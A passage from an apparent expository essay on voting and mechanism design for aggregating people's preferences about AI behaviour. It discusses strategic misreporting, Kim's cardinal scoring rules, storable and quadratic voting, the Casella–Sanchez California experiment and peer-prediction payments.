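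Suppose the 45 people who prefer F falsely rank R above W. W now loses to R by 100 to 0, so its probability falls to 0, while F's rises from 31% to 45%. The lie raises their average utility from 0.40 to 0.45 if W is worth 0.3 to them, but lowers it from 0.59 to 0.45 if W is worth 0.9. Lying can't raise F's probability above their share of the population.

Kim and colleagues tested the method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. On average, a group that misreported raised its favourite's probability by 6.1 percentage points under RLHF and 1.2 points under Nash learning. Under one version of the new method, the increase was less than 0.1 points.

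The drawback is that the model is less likely to give people what they prefer. People preferred RLHF's choice to a film picked at random 78% of the time, compared with 60% for the most proportional version of the new method. Other versions put more probability on options that do well in every contest. They can match RLHF's 78%, but when they do, they give no weight to some groups' favourites.

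## Can honest reporting of strength be an equilibrium?

The strategy-proof rules in the previous section either ignore strength or leave part of the decision to chance. Bayesian incentive compatibility is easier to satisfy, because it only requires honesty to be a voter's best choice on average, assuming everyone else is honest.

### Two options

When the only choice is between R and W, a voter who prefers R wants R to have the best possible chance, however mild her preference. She would submit whichever report gave R the best average chance, whether or not it was true. Honest reporting is therefore an equilibrium only if every report that favours R gives R the same average chance. Reported strength can still change the result in particular cases, but those changes must cancel out on average. But maximising welfare requires responding to every change in strength, and Kikuchi and Koriyama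 trace the dilemma of block voting to this conflict between honest reporting and maximising welfare.

*Anonymous voting in a heterogeneous society* (Azrieli, Jain and Kim, 2025) cites a 2014 proof by Azrieli and Kim that an ordinal rule is always optimal here if voters' utilities are independent and the organiser may give voters different weights. Schmitz and Tröger had studied voters who all look alike in advance. According to *A General Impossibility Theorem on Pareto Efficiency and Bayesian Incentive Compatibility* (Kikuchi and Koriyama, 2023), they found that simple majority is best if neither option has an advantage beforehand and utilities are independent, but that another rule may do better if utilities are correlated.

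An organiser who already knows the average strength on each side can build it into the rule. If voters look alike in advance, W should replace R when its share of the vote is greater than

(average loss of W's opponents) / (average gain of W's supporters + average loss of W's opponents)

In the running example, when W is worth 0.9, its supporters gain 0.9 and its opponents lose 0.1, so the threshold is 10% and W wins with 45 votes. When W is worth 0.3, the gain is 0.3 and the loss is 0.7, so the threshold is 70% and R wins. The rule chooses correctly both times and gives nobody a reason to lie, but the information about strength has to come from outside the ballots.

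Azrieli and colleagues found an exception for cases where the rule must treat all ballots alike even though some people usually have more at stake. In their example, three voters decide on a reform. Two of them each gain 10 or lose 100 from it, with equal chances, and the third gains or loses 1. The best ordinal rule requires unanimity, because a lone opponent may well be someone who loses 100. Average welfare under that rule is 2.625. A cardinal rule can also pass the reform when two voters report +10 and one reports −1, which adds 19 in one case out of eight and raises average welfare to 5.

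On its own, this change would tempt the third voter to block the reform by reporting −100. To prevent this, the rule also passes the reform when all three report −100, which almost never happens if they are honest. The reform then passes a quarter of the time whatever the third voter reports. A similar adjustment, for two reports of +1 and one of −100, keeps the other two honest. In effect, the two voters with high stakes decide between themselves, even though the rule doesn't specify who they are.

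The researchers prove that such cases exist for any number of voters from three up, but never for two. They concede that the method is fragile because it depends on everyone knowing how utilities are distributed. Under this rule, honesty only does as well as exaggeration, so a voter who likes to exaggerate loses nothing by it.

### Rankings and beliefs

With three or more options, voters can also misreport how they rank them. Majumdar and Sen (2004), in *Ordinally Bayesian Incentive Compatible Voting Rules*, looked for ranked rules under which honesty is best on average, whatever utilities underlie a voter's ranking. If voters think all rankings are equally likely, a large class of rules qualifies. For almost all other beliefs in which voters' preferences are independent, the only qualifying rule that respects unanimity is dictatorship.

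The difficulty comes from voters who are nearly indifferent between two options. Suppose one voter puts R just above W, another puts W just above R, and both put F far below. If the ballots RWF and WRF gave F different chances of winning, both voters would submit the one that gave F the smaller chance, since they mainly want to keep F out, and one of them would be lying. For both to vote honestly, the two ballots must therefore give F exactly the same chance.

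Under Borda with two voters, a voter who submits RWF can get F only if the other submits FWR, and a voter who submits WRF can get F only if the other submits FRW. Both pairs of ballots produce a three-way tie. The chances of getting F are equal if FWR and FRW are equally likely, but not if their probabilities are 17% and 16%. Majumdar and Sen's result covers beliefs under which no two sets of ballots have the same probability, so chances that depend on different ballots are never equal.

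This is a strict test, because a rule fails if even one kind of voter would lie. If the other four rankings in this example are equally likely, a voter who ranks RWF gains by putting W first only if she values it at more than 0.99. So when voters' beliefs are close to neutral, nearly all of them can still have no reason to lie.

Kim shows that under a neutral prior, efficiency and honesty don't conflict for ranked rules. A ranked rule is efficient if no other ranked rule gives every voter a higher expected utility. Kim proves that the efficient rules are exactly the scoring rules that give each rank points in proportion to its expected utility, possibly with different weights for different voters. Each of these rules is incentive compatible if ties are broken without favouring particular options. Before a voter adds her points, every option has the same chance of leading. Her points then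 give her first-ranked option the largest chance of winning and her second the next largest, so misreporting her order would only shift chances from options she prefers to options she likes less.

The rule can give different voters different points. If the first voter's middle option is worth ½ on average and the second's is worth ⅔, the rule can use (1, ½, 0) for the first and (1, ⅔, 0) for the second. With just these two voters, if the first is honest, her favourite wins two-thirds of the time and her middle option wins one-third of the time.

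Honesty is also possible under non-neutral beliefs if the options lie on a scale and each voter prefers options closer to her favourite. Nobody in the running example ranks W last, so R, W and F form such a scale, from most to least cautious. Kim proves that for almost all beliefs about such voters, any deterministic, unanimous and incentive-compatible ranked rule can depend only on voters' favourites. One such rule elects the median favourite, which in the example is R, and would do so however good W was.

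### Two voters and one question about strength

Kim's central example has two voters and three options. Each of the six rankings is equally likely for each voter, and her utility for her middle option is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. Borda is the best ordinal rule, because a middle option is worth ½ on average.

To do better, Kim asks each voter whether her middle option is worth at least some cut-off β. If it is, the option gets (1 + β)/2 points, the average utility of middle options above the cut-off. Otherwise it gets β/2 points, the average for those below the cut-off. With β = 1/√2, or about 0.71, the points are about 0.85 and 0.35. This is an (A,B)-scoring rule in which A and B each equal the average utility of the middle option among the voters who choose that score.

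Take a voter who ranks RWF and values W at *v*, and suppose the other voter is honest. For four of the other voter's six rankings, the answer about strength makes no difference. It matters in these two cases:

- The other voter submits WRF. Both rank F last, and they disagree about R and W. The voter who gives her middle option more points loses her favourite to it, and if both give the same, R and W tie. Claiming a high value for W instead of a low one always moves half the probability from R to W, which changes the first voter's utility by (*v* − 1)/2.
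- The other voter submits FWR. If she gives W 0.85, W wins either way. If she gives it 0.35, which happens with probability β, then W wins with 1.21 points if the first voter claims a high value. If the first voter claims a low value, R and F tie with 1 point each. The average gain from claiming a high value is β(*v* − ½).

Each ranking has probability 1/6, so the expected gain from claiming a high value is

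[(*v* − 1)/2 + β(*v* − ½)] / 6

For a voter exactly at the cut-off, *v* = β and the gain from reporting a high value is (2β² − 1)/12. This is zero when β = 1/√2, so she is indifferent. Because the gain rises with *v*, everyone above that cut-off prefers to report a high value and everyone below it a low one. If Kim had chosen a cut-off of 0.6, a voter just above it would have gained about 0.02 by falsely reporting a low value.

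The answers lead to these chances for the voter who ranks RWF:

| Her answer about W | R wins | W wins | F wins | Her utility if W is worth 0.9 | Her utility if W is worth 0.71 | Her utility if W is worth 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 52.4% | 47.6% | 0% | **0.95** | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| Low | 66.7% | 27.4% | 5.9% | 0.91 | 0.86 | **0.75** |

The question about strength works because each answer involves a trade-off. A voter who claims a high value protects herself from F but makes her favourite less likely.

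The next table gives the average total utility of both voters under Borda and Kim's rule, and the most that a rule could achieve if it were based on their true utilities. The first voter ranks RWF throughout.

| Other voter's ranking | Borda | Kim's rule | True utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| RWF | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| RFW | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| WRF | 1.5 | 1.604 | 1.667 |
| WFR | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| FRW | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
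| FWR | 1 | 1.146 | 1.167 |
| Average | 1.583 (114/72) | 1.625 (117/72) | 1.639 (118/72) |

To derive the last column, let the other voter's middle option be worth *w*. If both rank R first, R is worth 2. If the other submits WRF, the totals are 1 + *w* for R and 1 + *v* for W, and the larger of two independent uniform values averages ⅔, which gives 5/3. If she submits WFR, W wins with 1 + *v*, and if she submits FRW, R wins with 1 + *w*, so both average 3/2. If she submits FWR, the best total is either 1, from R or F, or *v* + *w*, from W, whichever is greater. That averages 7/6. The mean of the six results is

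(2 + 2 + 5/3 + 3/2 + 3/2 + 7/6) / 6 = 118/72

One honest answer about strength recovers three-quarters of what Borda loses, but the improvement is small because Borda loses only 3.4% of the best possible total.

### Larger groups and longer lists

Kim extends the result to any group of at least five voters whose utilities have the same distribution. Under a neutral prior, some incentive-compatible cardinal rule gives these groups higher expected welfare than any ordinal rule. The same is true of groups of two or four if the middle option is, on average, worth no more than halfway between the best and the worst.

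The proof starts with the voter whose value is at the cut-off. She gains by reporting a low value if the cut-off is near 0 and a high value if it is near 1, so the advantage of reporting high over low changes sign somewhere in between. If the advantage passes through zero, the proof uses the cut-off where it equals zero. If it jumps across zero, the jump is due to ties, which Kim breaks with a lottery that makes the voter indifferent.

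Before the voters learn their own preferences, they all have the same prospects, so each expects to gain from the change. The claim that the new rule is better therefore doesn't require comparing one person's utility with another's.

With more than three options, the theorem guarantees some improvement over the best ordinal rule, but too little to notice. Kim's construction uses strength only when all the voters have the same three options at the top, and otherwise applies the best ordinal rule. With five voters, that happens once in 256 votes when there are four options, and about once in 200 million when there are ten. Kim did not find the best incentive-compatible rule analytically, but the published version of the paper (2017) adds numerical results about such rules.

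### Why some welfare is always lost

Kim's rule falls 1/72 short of the best possible total in the example. Kikuchi and Koriyama show why honest voting can't close such gaps by proving that only a dictatorship can be both incentive compatible and fully efficient. Their standard of efficiency is stricter than the one Kim applies to ranked rules, because they compare a rule with all others, including those that use exact utilities. Kim's rule beats every ordinal rule but isn't fully efficient, so the two results are compatible.

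The proof first shows that a fully efficient rule must maximise some weighted sum of voters' utilities. Suppose a voter has no more than half the total weight and values three options at 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. Reporting 1 for the best and 0 for the worst never harms her. Any combination of utilities is possible in the model, so this exaggeration will sometimes change the result in her favour, and honesty isn't her best strategy. The argument holds however voters' utilities are correlated, and they probably are correlated in AI consultations.

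The theorem doesn't strictly apply to Kim's example, because on the 0-to-1 scale everyone's best and worst options are already at the limits. But voters can exaggerate about the middle option instead. Suppose the rule elects the option with the highest total of reported utilities, and the other voter is honest. A voter whose middle option is worth *v* and who reports *x* gets an average utility of

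[4.5 + *v* + (2*v* − 1.5)*x*] / 6

This is a straight line in *x*, so she should report 1 if *v* is above ¾ and 0 if it is below. Börgers and Postl had already shown in 2009 that full efficiency and honesty conflict for two voters with opposite rankings of three options.

Ehlers, Majumdar and colleagues (2016) proved that every incentive-compatible rule that meets a continuity condition must be ordinal. Kikuchi and Koriyama's summary suggests that "ordinal" is meant broadly here, so the rule may respond to a voter's preferences between lotteries. On that reading, the rule can use where W falls between her best and worst options, but not a claim that the whole decision matters more to her than to others. The remaining way to approach full efficiency is to link many separate decisions, as a budget of votes does.

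### Comparing (A,B)-scoring rules

Giles and Postl study the whole family of (A,B)-scoring rules in a model with three options, where each voter knows only her own utilities. They find that every symmetric equilibrium (one where all voters follow the same strategy) is sincere. In a wide range of settings there is only one such equilibrium, so they can compare how well different rules perform when people vote strategically.

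They measure effectiveness with a modified version of Robert Weber's 1978 measure, which divides a rule's improvement over a random choice by the improvement the best possible choice would make. In their computations, the most effective rules let voters express intensity, unlike plurality and Borda. An earlier version, *Equilibrium and Welfare of Two-Parameter Scoring Rules* (Postl and Giles, 2012), reports that the best (A,B)-rule loses significantly less welfare than plurality or approval voting.

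Weber's original measure gives the following results for Kim's example, and for a very large electorate with the same distribution of utilities:

| Rule, with strategic voters | Two voters | Very large electorate |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality or negative voting | 78% | 82% |
| Approval | 87% | 96% |
| Borda | 91% | 95% |
| Best two-level rule | 98% | 99% |

In a large electorate with a neutral prior, the two close races that matter to a voter are equally likely, so the cut-off is ½ and the two levels are ¼ and ¾.

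Approval voting records strength but, as Giles and Postl explain, leaves rankings ambiguous. In Kim's example, voters tick their middle option in equilibrium if they value it above about 0.78. If both voters rank R first, W second and F third, and value W at 0.9, both tick R and W. R and W then tie, so W wins half the time even though both voters prefer R. A two-level rule elects R. Such ties are common with two voters but rare with many, so approval does much better in the last column.

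Approval voting also has an advantage when people want the same thing but have different information. Ahn and Oliveros (2010), in *Approval Voting and Scoring Rules with Common Values*, prove that in this setting the best equilibrium under approval voting is more efficient than the best under plurality or negative voting, for any number of voters. The question of which warning best prevents accidents may fit this setting.

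In large elections, a 0-to-100 score ballot is strategically equivalent to an approval ballot because the ballots in between are mixtures of the extreme ones. An (A,B)-rule avoids this if A is above 0 and B is below 1, because none of its ballots is then a mixture of the others. It has twelve ballots, two for each of the six ways to rank the candidates. The top candidate gets 1, the bottom gets 0, and the middle gets either A or B. For example, a mixture equal to the ballot that gives 1 to R, B to W and 0 to F could include only ballots that give 1 to R and 0 to F. The only other ballot that does so gives A to W, so no mixture of other ballots can give W an average of B. The same argument works for the other eleven ballots.

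When voters' utilities are independent and no option is favoured, even the best possible choice adds little welfare over a random one, which the percentages in the table don't show. With 1,000 voters, expected welfare is 500 for a random choice, 513.4 under Borda, 513.9 under the best two-level rule and 514.1 for the best possible choice. In the running example, the compromise raised the welfare of just 100 people from 55 to 90, because they all agreed about how good W was. Recording strength is most valuable when utilities are correlated like this, but Kim's theorem assumes they are independent.

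### When voters know that one option is popular

On many AI questions, people can guess what others will prefer. In OpenAI's survey, a model that followed the company's existing rules agreed with participants' rankings about 80% of the time, so someone who expected participants to prefer the kind of answer assistants already give would often have been right.

To see what this does to honesty, suppose people expect 40% of voters to rank W first and 30% each to rank R and F first, with the remaining places equally likely. The rule gives the middle option ¼ or ¾. If everyone else is honest, a voter who ranks RWF should expect W to lead, with R and F equally far behind. Let *r* be the chance of a close race for first place between R and F, divided by the chance of one between W and R. Under a neutral prior *r* is 1. When W is popular it is smaller, and the voter may gain from one of two lies:

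- She can rank W last. This helps R against W but also helps F against W, and it pays if W is worth less than (1 − *r*)/3 to her.
- She can rank W first. This helps W against F but also helps W against R, and it pays if W is worth more than (2 + *r*)/3 to her.

| Situation | *r* | Falsely ranks W last if it is worth less than | Falsely ranks W first if it is worth more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral prior | 1 | Never | Never |
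| W popular, 100 voters | About 0.3 | 0.23 | 0.77 |
| W popular, 1,000 voters | About 0.03 | 0.32 | 0.68 |

If these voters' utilities for W are uniformly distributed, almost half of them would misstate their order in a group of 100, and about two-thirds would in a group of 1,000. The preferences are equally lopsided in both groups, but chance is less likely to overturn W's lead in the larger one, so a close race between R and F becomes too unlikely to matter. The neutral prior is therefore a more fragile assumption for a survey of 1,000 people than for a panel of 100.

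The thresholds don't depend on the exact values of A and B, and they apply to Borda too. Approval voting avoids both lies because the ballot doesn't record how a voter orders the options she ticks, or the ones she leaves unticked. Nunez (2010), in *Sincere Scoring Rules*, proves that approval is the only scoring rule that leads strategic voters to be sincere in three-candidate Poisson games, though it can fail with more than three candidates. Giles and Postl found that voters are sincere throughout the (A,B) family, but this can't extend to beliefs like those in the table. An organiser who keeps A above 0 and B below 1 gets more information from voters who have no idea what others think, but gives other voters more ways to lie.

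Lopsided beliefs can also keep rankings honest. *Incentive-compatible voting rules with positively correlated beliefs* (Bhargava, Majumdar and Sen, 2015) studies voters who think others are likely to share their preferences. Kikuchi and Koriyama report that in some such cases, voters still rank honestly under rules far less restrictive than dictatorship, even if their beliefs change slightly. The running example shows why. Suppose a voter who ranks RWF expects R to lead. Ranking W last would help F against R, and ranking W first would help W against R, so she has no reason to do either. But she also has little reason to give W the higher score, even when that would be the honest answer about strength, because a close race between W and F seems unlikely.

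Lotteries offer another partial escape. In *Some further results on random OBIC rules*, Karmokar, Majumdar and Roy (2024) identify non-neutral beliefs under which a ranked lottery can keep reports honest while giving some probability to compromise options. Random dictatorship in the running example never gives them any. Such a ranked lottery still uses only the order of preferences, not their strength.

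If everyone knows the 55–45 split in the running example, the result under the two-level rule no longer depends on strength. The 55 can rank R first, give their middle option ¼, and divide their second places equally between W and F. R then has at least 55 points, while W or F gets only about 52 even if the other 45 all rank it first. The majority can therefore elect R whether W is worth 0.9 or 0.3, as it can under approval voting and on a score ballot.

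An organiser can't change which options are popular, but can make it harder for voters to guess how others will vote by not publishing running totals and by asking about unfamiliar options. A neutral prior is more plausible for responses written specially for a survey, as in CoVal, than for a familiar dispute over whether an assistant should refuse.

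## Does a limited budget of votes keep stated strength honest?

On a single question, a voter loses nothing by exaggerating the strength of her preference. But if she has a limited supply of votes for several questions, exaggerating on one leaves her fewer votes for the others. This approach suits an AI constitution, which has many clauses that people can vote on together. Voting on several clauses also lets voters compare them. On the 0-to-1 scale, a voter's scores on a two-option question don't show how strong her preference is, but she can still say which of two clauses matters more to her.

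Suppose the hundred people in the running example choose between R and W, and also vote on a second question where getting their way is worth 0.5 to each of them. Everyone has one vote per question and one bonus vote to add to either. If W is worth 0.9, the 55 who prefer R would each lose only 0.1 if W won, so they use their bonus votes on the second question. The 45 who prefer W would each gain 0.9, so they use theirs on the first, and W wins by 90 votes to 55. If W is worth only 0.3, the 55 each have 0.7 at stake in the first question and the 45 each have 0.3, so only the 55 use their bonus votes there, and R wins by 110 to 45. The better option wins both times, even though everyone votes in their own interest. The example assumes that voters think an extra vote is equally likely to decide either question.

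### Linking many decisions

*Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (Jackson and Sonnenschein, 2005) shows that the conflict between honesty and efficiency almost disappears when a group makes many similar decisions together. In the paper's example, two people choose between two options. Each prefers one option with a strength of 1 or 2, and the four combinations of option and strength are equally likely. With a single decision, anyone asked about strength would say 2, so the best rule that keeps people honest is a vote with a coin toss for ties. If each person gains the strength of her preference when her option is chosen and nothing otherwise, the vote gives an average combined gain of 2.25. Choosing according to true strengths would give 2.375.

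Suppose two such decisions are linked, and each person names the one she cares about more. If the two people disagree about a decision that only one of them named, the person who named it gets her way. A coin toss settles any other dispute. Naming a decision raises a person's chance of winning a dispute over it from 25% to 75%, so she names the one that is worth more to her. The average total rises to 2.3125 per decision, which recovers half of what the simple vote loses.

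The full method has three steps:

1. The organiser works out how often a typical person holds each possible preference. In the example, each of the four comes up a quarter of the time.
2. Each person reports a preference on every decision, and must use each possible report that often. With 100 decisions, she uses each one 25 times.
3. The organiser treats the reports as true and picks the option with the higher total on each decision.

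Anyone who reports a 2 where her preference is only a 1 must make up for it by reporting a 1 elsewhere. If her true preference there is a 2, she wins more often where it matters less to her. The quotas force some false reports, because nobody's preferences match them exactly. In the example, an average person must misreport on about 7 decisions out of 100, or about 70 out of 10,000. The share of forced misreports shrinks in proportion to 1/√*K* for *K* decisions. *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)* (Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel, 2022) corrected one bound in the 2007 paper, but the theorem stands.

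The theorem covers any finite list of options, so it would also apply to a hundred requests with the options R, W and F. But it assumes that the organiser knows the distribution of preferences, and that each person's preferences are independent from one decision to the next and independent of other people's. A person who supported 80 of 100 clauses would have to report opposing 30 of those. To stop groups from coordinating, the organiser replaces a group's reports with random ones if they depart too far from the pattern that independent voters would produce. People who honestly share a set of values could also fail that check. Casella and Gelman (2008), in *A simple scheme to improve the efficiency of referenda*, object that the method is complex and requires the planner to know too much.

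### Storable votes

Under Alessandra Casella's storable votes system, voters receive a stock of votes and divide it among several yes-or-no proposals as they like, without quotas. Casella and Gelman study a simple version for referendums, in which each voter has one regular vote per proposal and a single bonus vote. If strength of preference follows the same distribution for every proposal, and support and opposition are symmetrical, the only equilibrium is for each voter to use the bonus vote on the proposal she cares about most.

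The benefit depends on the size of the bonus. With three proposals and intensities distributed uniformly between 0 and 1, a bonus vote equal to a regular vote increases majority voting's advantage over a coin toss by about 6%, according to Casella and Gelman's formula for a voter's chance of winning. If the bonus is worth four regular votes, this gain disappears, because other people's bonus votes outweigh the voter's regular ones. In a variant where nobody knows in advance how popular each proposal is, the bonus vote helps whatever its size.

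When supporters and opponents feel equally strongly on average, the gain per person shrinks towards zero as the electorate grows. It persists if one side tends to feel more strongly, as in the running example when W is worth 0.9. *An Experimental Study of Storable Votes*, by Casella, Gelman and Palfrey, found that people in laboratory experiments cast more votes on decisions they felt more strongly about. Their strategies differed from those the theory predicted, but welfare came close to its predictions.

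In a constitution of 95 clauses, a single bonus vote shows which clause a person cares about most, but not how strongly she feels about the other 94. More bonus votes would not solve this, because a strategic voter in a large electorate puts them all on one clause, for the same reason that she uses only the ends of a 0-to-100 scale.

### Quadratic voting

Quadratic voting avoids this by requiring more credits for each vote than for the one before. A voter who casts *v* votes on a clause uses *v*² credits, so the first vote takes 1 credit, the second 3 more and the third 5 more. *Voting Squared* (2015) proposes quadratic voting as a remedy for the tyranny of the majority, and argues that older remedies such as supermajority rules can cause gridlock or corruption.

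Let *u* be how much a voter gains from getting her way on a clause, and suppose each vote on any clause has the same chance *q* of deciding the result. Another vote is then worth *qu* to her. When she already has *v* votes on the clause, a little more costs 2*v* credits per vote, so a credit spent there buys

*qu* / (2*v*)

If this were higher on one clause than on another, she could gain by moving credits to it. At her best allocation, it is therefore equal on all clauses, so *v* is proportional to *u*. When everyone votes this way, the totals measure how strongly each side feels.

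Lalley and Weyl (2014) point out in *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting* that only a quadratic cost leads people to cast votes in proportion to how much they care, because the price of the next vote has to rise by the same amount with each vote. If *v* votes cost *v*³ credits, for instance, someone who cared four times as much about a clause would cast only twice as many votes on it.

Suppose a voter has 100 credits for three clauses, which are worth 6, 3 and 2 to her. The square root of 6² + 3² + 2² is 7, so her best allocation gives each clause 10/7 votes per unit of value:

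| Allocation | Votes on the three clauses | Credits spent | Expected gain, divided by *q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to value | 8.57, 4.29, 2.86 | 73.5, 18.4, 8.2 | **70.0** |
| Everything on the first clause | 10, 0, 0 | 100, 0, 0 | 60.0 |
| Equal shares | 5.77, 5.77, 5.77 | 33.3, 33.3, 33.3 | 63.5 |

If she exaggerates her interest in the first clause, she loses more on the other two than she gains on the first. If every vote took one credit instead, the proportional split would be worth about 445, and putting all 100 votes on the first clause would be worth 600.

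In the running example, with 100 credits for the two questions, W beats R by 393 votes to 108 when it is worth 0.9, and R beats W by 448 to 232 when it is worth 0.3.

When everyone has the same budget, a person's votes show how much each clause matters to her relative to the others, but not how much she has at stake overall compared with other people. Someone who cares about only one clause casts 10 votes on it, while someone who cares equally about 100 clauses, including that one, casts one vote on each, even if that clause matters as much to her as it does to the first person.

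### What the equilibrium results cover

Lalley and Weyl analyse one decision between two options, where people buy votes with money. Each voter knows her own value for the outcome. Values are independent draws from a known distribution that covers a limited range without gaps. They smooth the result near a tie, so that one extra vote never flips it completely. In every equilibrium where voters with the same value act alike, the share of welfare lost tends to zero as the number of voters, *N*, grows.

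If the average value is zero, so that neither side starts with an advantage, everyone buys votes nearly in proportion to her value. As the number of voters *N* grows, the number of votes each person buys shrinks in proportion to *N*^(−1/4).

If one side has an advantage, people buy far fewer votes, of order 1/*N* each, and the total settles near a fixed number. When the smoothing is slight, someone on the losing side with an extreme value, whom Lalley and Weyl call an extremist, can find it worthwhile to buy enough votes to overturn the result alone. The total has to stay high enough to deter all but the most extreme, and the chance that the electorate contains even one person that extreme is of order 1/*N*. So, contrary to the simple derivation, votes don't all have the same chance of mattering, but the exceptions are too rare to cause much loss.

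Buying votes with money would give rich people more influence, so *Quadratic Voting* (Lalley and Weyl, 2018) proposes "voice credits" instead. However, the proof for money doesn't carry over to a budget of credits for many clauses. *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences* (Casella and Sanchez, 2017) reports that no one has analyzed equilibrium theoretically for that case. It gives a model, suggested by Weyl, that assumes equal chances and leads to the proportional allocation above. Casella and Sanchez think the chances are unlikely to be equal in general, though voters may not notice the differences.

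### Ways around the budget

When a vote is more likely to matter on some clauses than on others, a strategic voter multiplies each clause's value by that chance and divides her votes in proportion to the results. Suppose the voter with values of 6, 3 and 2 thinks the first clause is so popular that a vote on it is only a tenth as likely to matter as a vote on either of the others. Her best allocation becomes 1.6, 8.2 and 5.5 votes, so the clause she values most gets the fewest.

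Bonus votes have the same problem. If 80% of voters use theirs on one clause and 10% on another, a bonus vote on the first clause is less likely to be decisive. By Casella and Gelman's formula, a voter should use hers on the first clause only if she values it at least 1.6 times as much as the second.

In the running example, W can still win when people think their votes are more likely to matter on one question than on the other. When W is worth 0.9, it wins under quadratic voting unless people think a vote on the first question is more than seven times as likely to matter as a vote on the second. With a bonus vote, W wins if that ratio is between about 0.56 and 5. Outside those limits, R wins.

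Voters can gain by colluding because the first few votes on any clause take fewer credits than later ones. Suppose four people have 100 credits each, and each cares about a different clause. If they vote separately, each puts 10 votes on her own clause. If they agree to spend 25 credits each on all four clauses, each person casts 5 votes per clause and every clause gets 20. The agreement would change nothing if every vote took the same number of credits. Each member would do better still by breaking the agreement and spending all her credits on her own clause, so a secret ballot makes such deals harder to enforce.

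One person can do the same with fake identities. *Fair Decisions through Plurality* (2025) gives a clause's total as the sum of the square roots of the credits each voter spends on it. Someone with 100 credits gets 10 votes from one account, but 20 if she splits them evenly among four. If each of the four accounts has its own 100 credits, she gets 40. The paper suggests that its modified crowdfunding formula could also replace the standard one in voting.

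Whoever chooses the clauses can weaken one side by adding a clause that its voters have to use some of their votes on. If the organisers add a fourth clause that is worth 7 to the voter in the table, her votes on the original three fall by about 29%, to 6.1, 3.0 and 2.0. People who are indifferent to the new clause keep all their votes for the others. Score ballots also give whoever writes the list of options power over the result, and a budget doesn't remove that power.

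Tactical voting returns when a question has more than two options. Suppose voters can spend credits for or against each of R, W and F. If every pair of options is equally likely to be in a close race, a voter does best by casting votes in proportion to how far each option's utility is above or below her average, so her votes reveal the strength of her preferences. But if only R and W are in contention, a member of the larger group with 100 credits for this question alone casts 7.1 votes for R and 7.1 against W, whether her utility for W is 0.9 or 0.3. If she has to share the credits with other questions, her votes again reveal some information about strength, because she spends less on this question when the gap between R and W is small.

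### A test on California propositions

Casella and Sanchez tested both kinds of voting on four propositions that campaigners were preparing for California's November 2016 ballot. These covered bilingual education, immigration checks by police, teachers' tenure and public votes on infrastructure bonds. In May 2016, they recruited 647 Californians through Mechanical Turk. Participants first voted on each proposition in the ordinary way, then divided 100 points among the four by importance.

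Half the participants received one bonus vote. The rest used a simplified form of quadratic voting, in which they chose among four votes of weight 1, three of weight 1.2, two of weight 1.5 and one of weight 2. The researchers avoided the special software and training video that earlier opinion surveys had needed. The researchers also promised $250 to an organisation working for any proposition that passed, to give people a reason to vote carefully.

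Of those with a bonus vote, 74% used it on the proposition they had given the most points. In the quadratic group, 40% chose the single heavy vote, although based on their points only 24% should have.

In the actual count, neither method changed any result. The immigration proposition came closest, failing by 124.6 to 124.4 under quadratic voting. To see what might happen in similar electorates, the researchers drew 10,000 random samples from each group's responses. They measured welfare by adding up the winning side's points on each proposition. "Possible gain" in the table means the difference in welfare between random decisions and the best possible ones.

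| Result of the simulations | Bonus vote | Quadratic voting |
|---|---|---|
| Participants after exclusions | 306 | 313 |
| Samples where a minority won at least once* | 35% | 30% |
| Share of the possible gain under majority voting* | 71% | 94% |
| Share of the possible gain under the new method* | 85% | 98% |
| Part of majority voting's loss that the method recovered, using people's actual votes | 29% | 64% |
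| Samples with a minority win where welfare fell, using people's actual votes | 28% | 36% |

*Averages over four models of how people use their votes, including their actual choices and the theory's recommendations.

The methods raised average welfare, but the differences in the share of the gain were not statistically significant. The two columns also come from different samples, and majority voting left much less room for improvement in the quadratic group. When Casella and Sanchez combined the samples and simulated people's choices, quadratic voting captured 97% of the possible gain, the bonus vote 94% and majority voting 89%.

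The points came from unrewarded answers, so the welfare figures depend on people having reported their priorities honestly. Quadratic voting did better in this data when the researchers added a regular vote on every proposition, because people had put too many of their votes on a few propositions.

### Paying people for their answers

Money can also give voters a reason to be honest. In the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanisms that Casella and Sanchez describe, people state how much they would pay for a decision, then pay or receive an amount that depends on how their statement affects the result. The amounts are calculated so that honesty is the best strategy. But groups can collude, some people may be unable to pay, and people with more to spend have more influence.

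Peer-prediction payments depend on other people's answers rather than on the decision. Chen, Feng and colleagues propose a simple version for rankings in *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (2026). For each pair of options, a respondent gains a point for every peer who orders the pair the same way and loses one for every peer who orders it the opposite way. Someone who submits RWF therefore gets 3 points from a peer who submits RWF, 1 from a peer who submits WRF and −3 from a peer who submits FWR.

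The method works if everyone sees a noisy version of the same underlying order and nobody knows in advance which options are better. A respondent who finds one explanation clearer than another should then think a peer is more likely to agree than disagree, so an honest ranking gives her the highest expected payment. Chen and colleagues prove that an honest ranking also gives her at least as good a chance of reaching any given payment as any other ranking would, so it is best even for people who dislike risk. Her ranking and payment don't reflect how far apart the options are, even if she knows it.

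The assumption fails when people know that their values differ, because someone in the minority can then earn more by copying the majority. In the running example, a person who honestly submits FWR agrees with 44 peers and disagrees completely with 55, so she loses a third of a point per peer on average. If she submits RWF instead, she gains a third of a point per peer.

If everyone agreed to submit the same ranking, whatever they thought, they would all earn at least as much as by answering honestly. Chen and colleagues suggest shuffling and rewording the responses so that people have no shared labels to coordinate on. This is harder when the responses are clauses whose meaning everyone recognises. They also tested the payments on real rankings of ten kinds of sushi, where the assumption might not hold. People's actual rankings usually earned more than random ones, but without the theory's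 full guarantee.

In *Eliciting Informed Preferences* (Camara, Immorlica and Lucier, 2025), people predict the margin of a vote between two options, then vote, and the majority's choice wins. Large payments for accurate predictions encourage them to learn about the options before voting. This can make votes better informed, but each vote still records only which option a person prefers.

Chen and colleagues assume that respondents care only about the payment. A voter who also cares about the result may gain by lying. If a lie would cost her $1 in payments and raise the chance of getting her preferred policy by 1 in 1,000, she gains by lying if the policy is worth more than $1,000 to her. On a small panel where the lie raised that chance by 1 in 10, she would gain if the policy were worth more than $10. The organiser can raise these thresholds by paying more, but larger payments also give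 people who know they are in the minority a stronger reason to copy the majority.

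## What do real respondents do when asked how strongly they feel?

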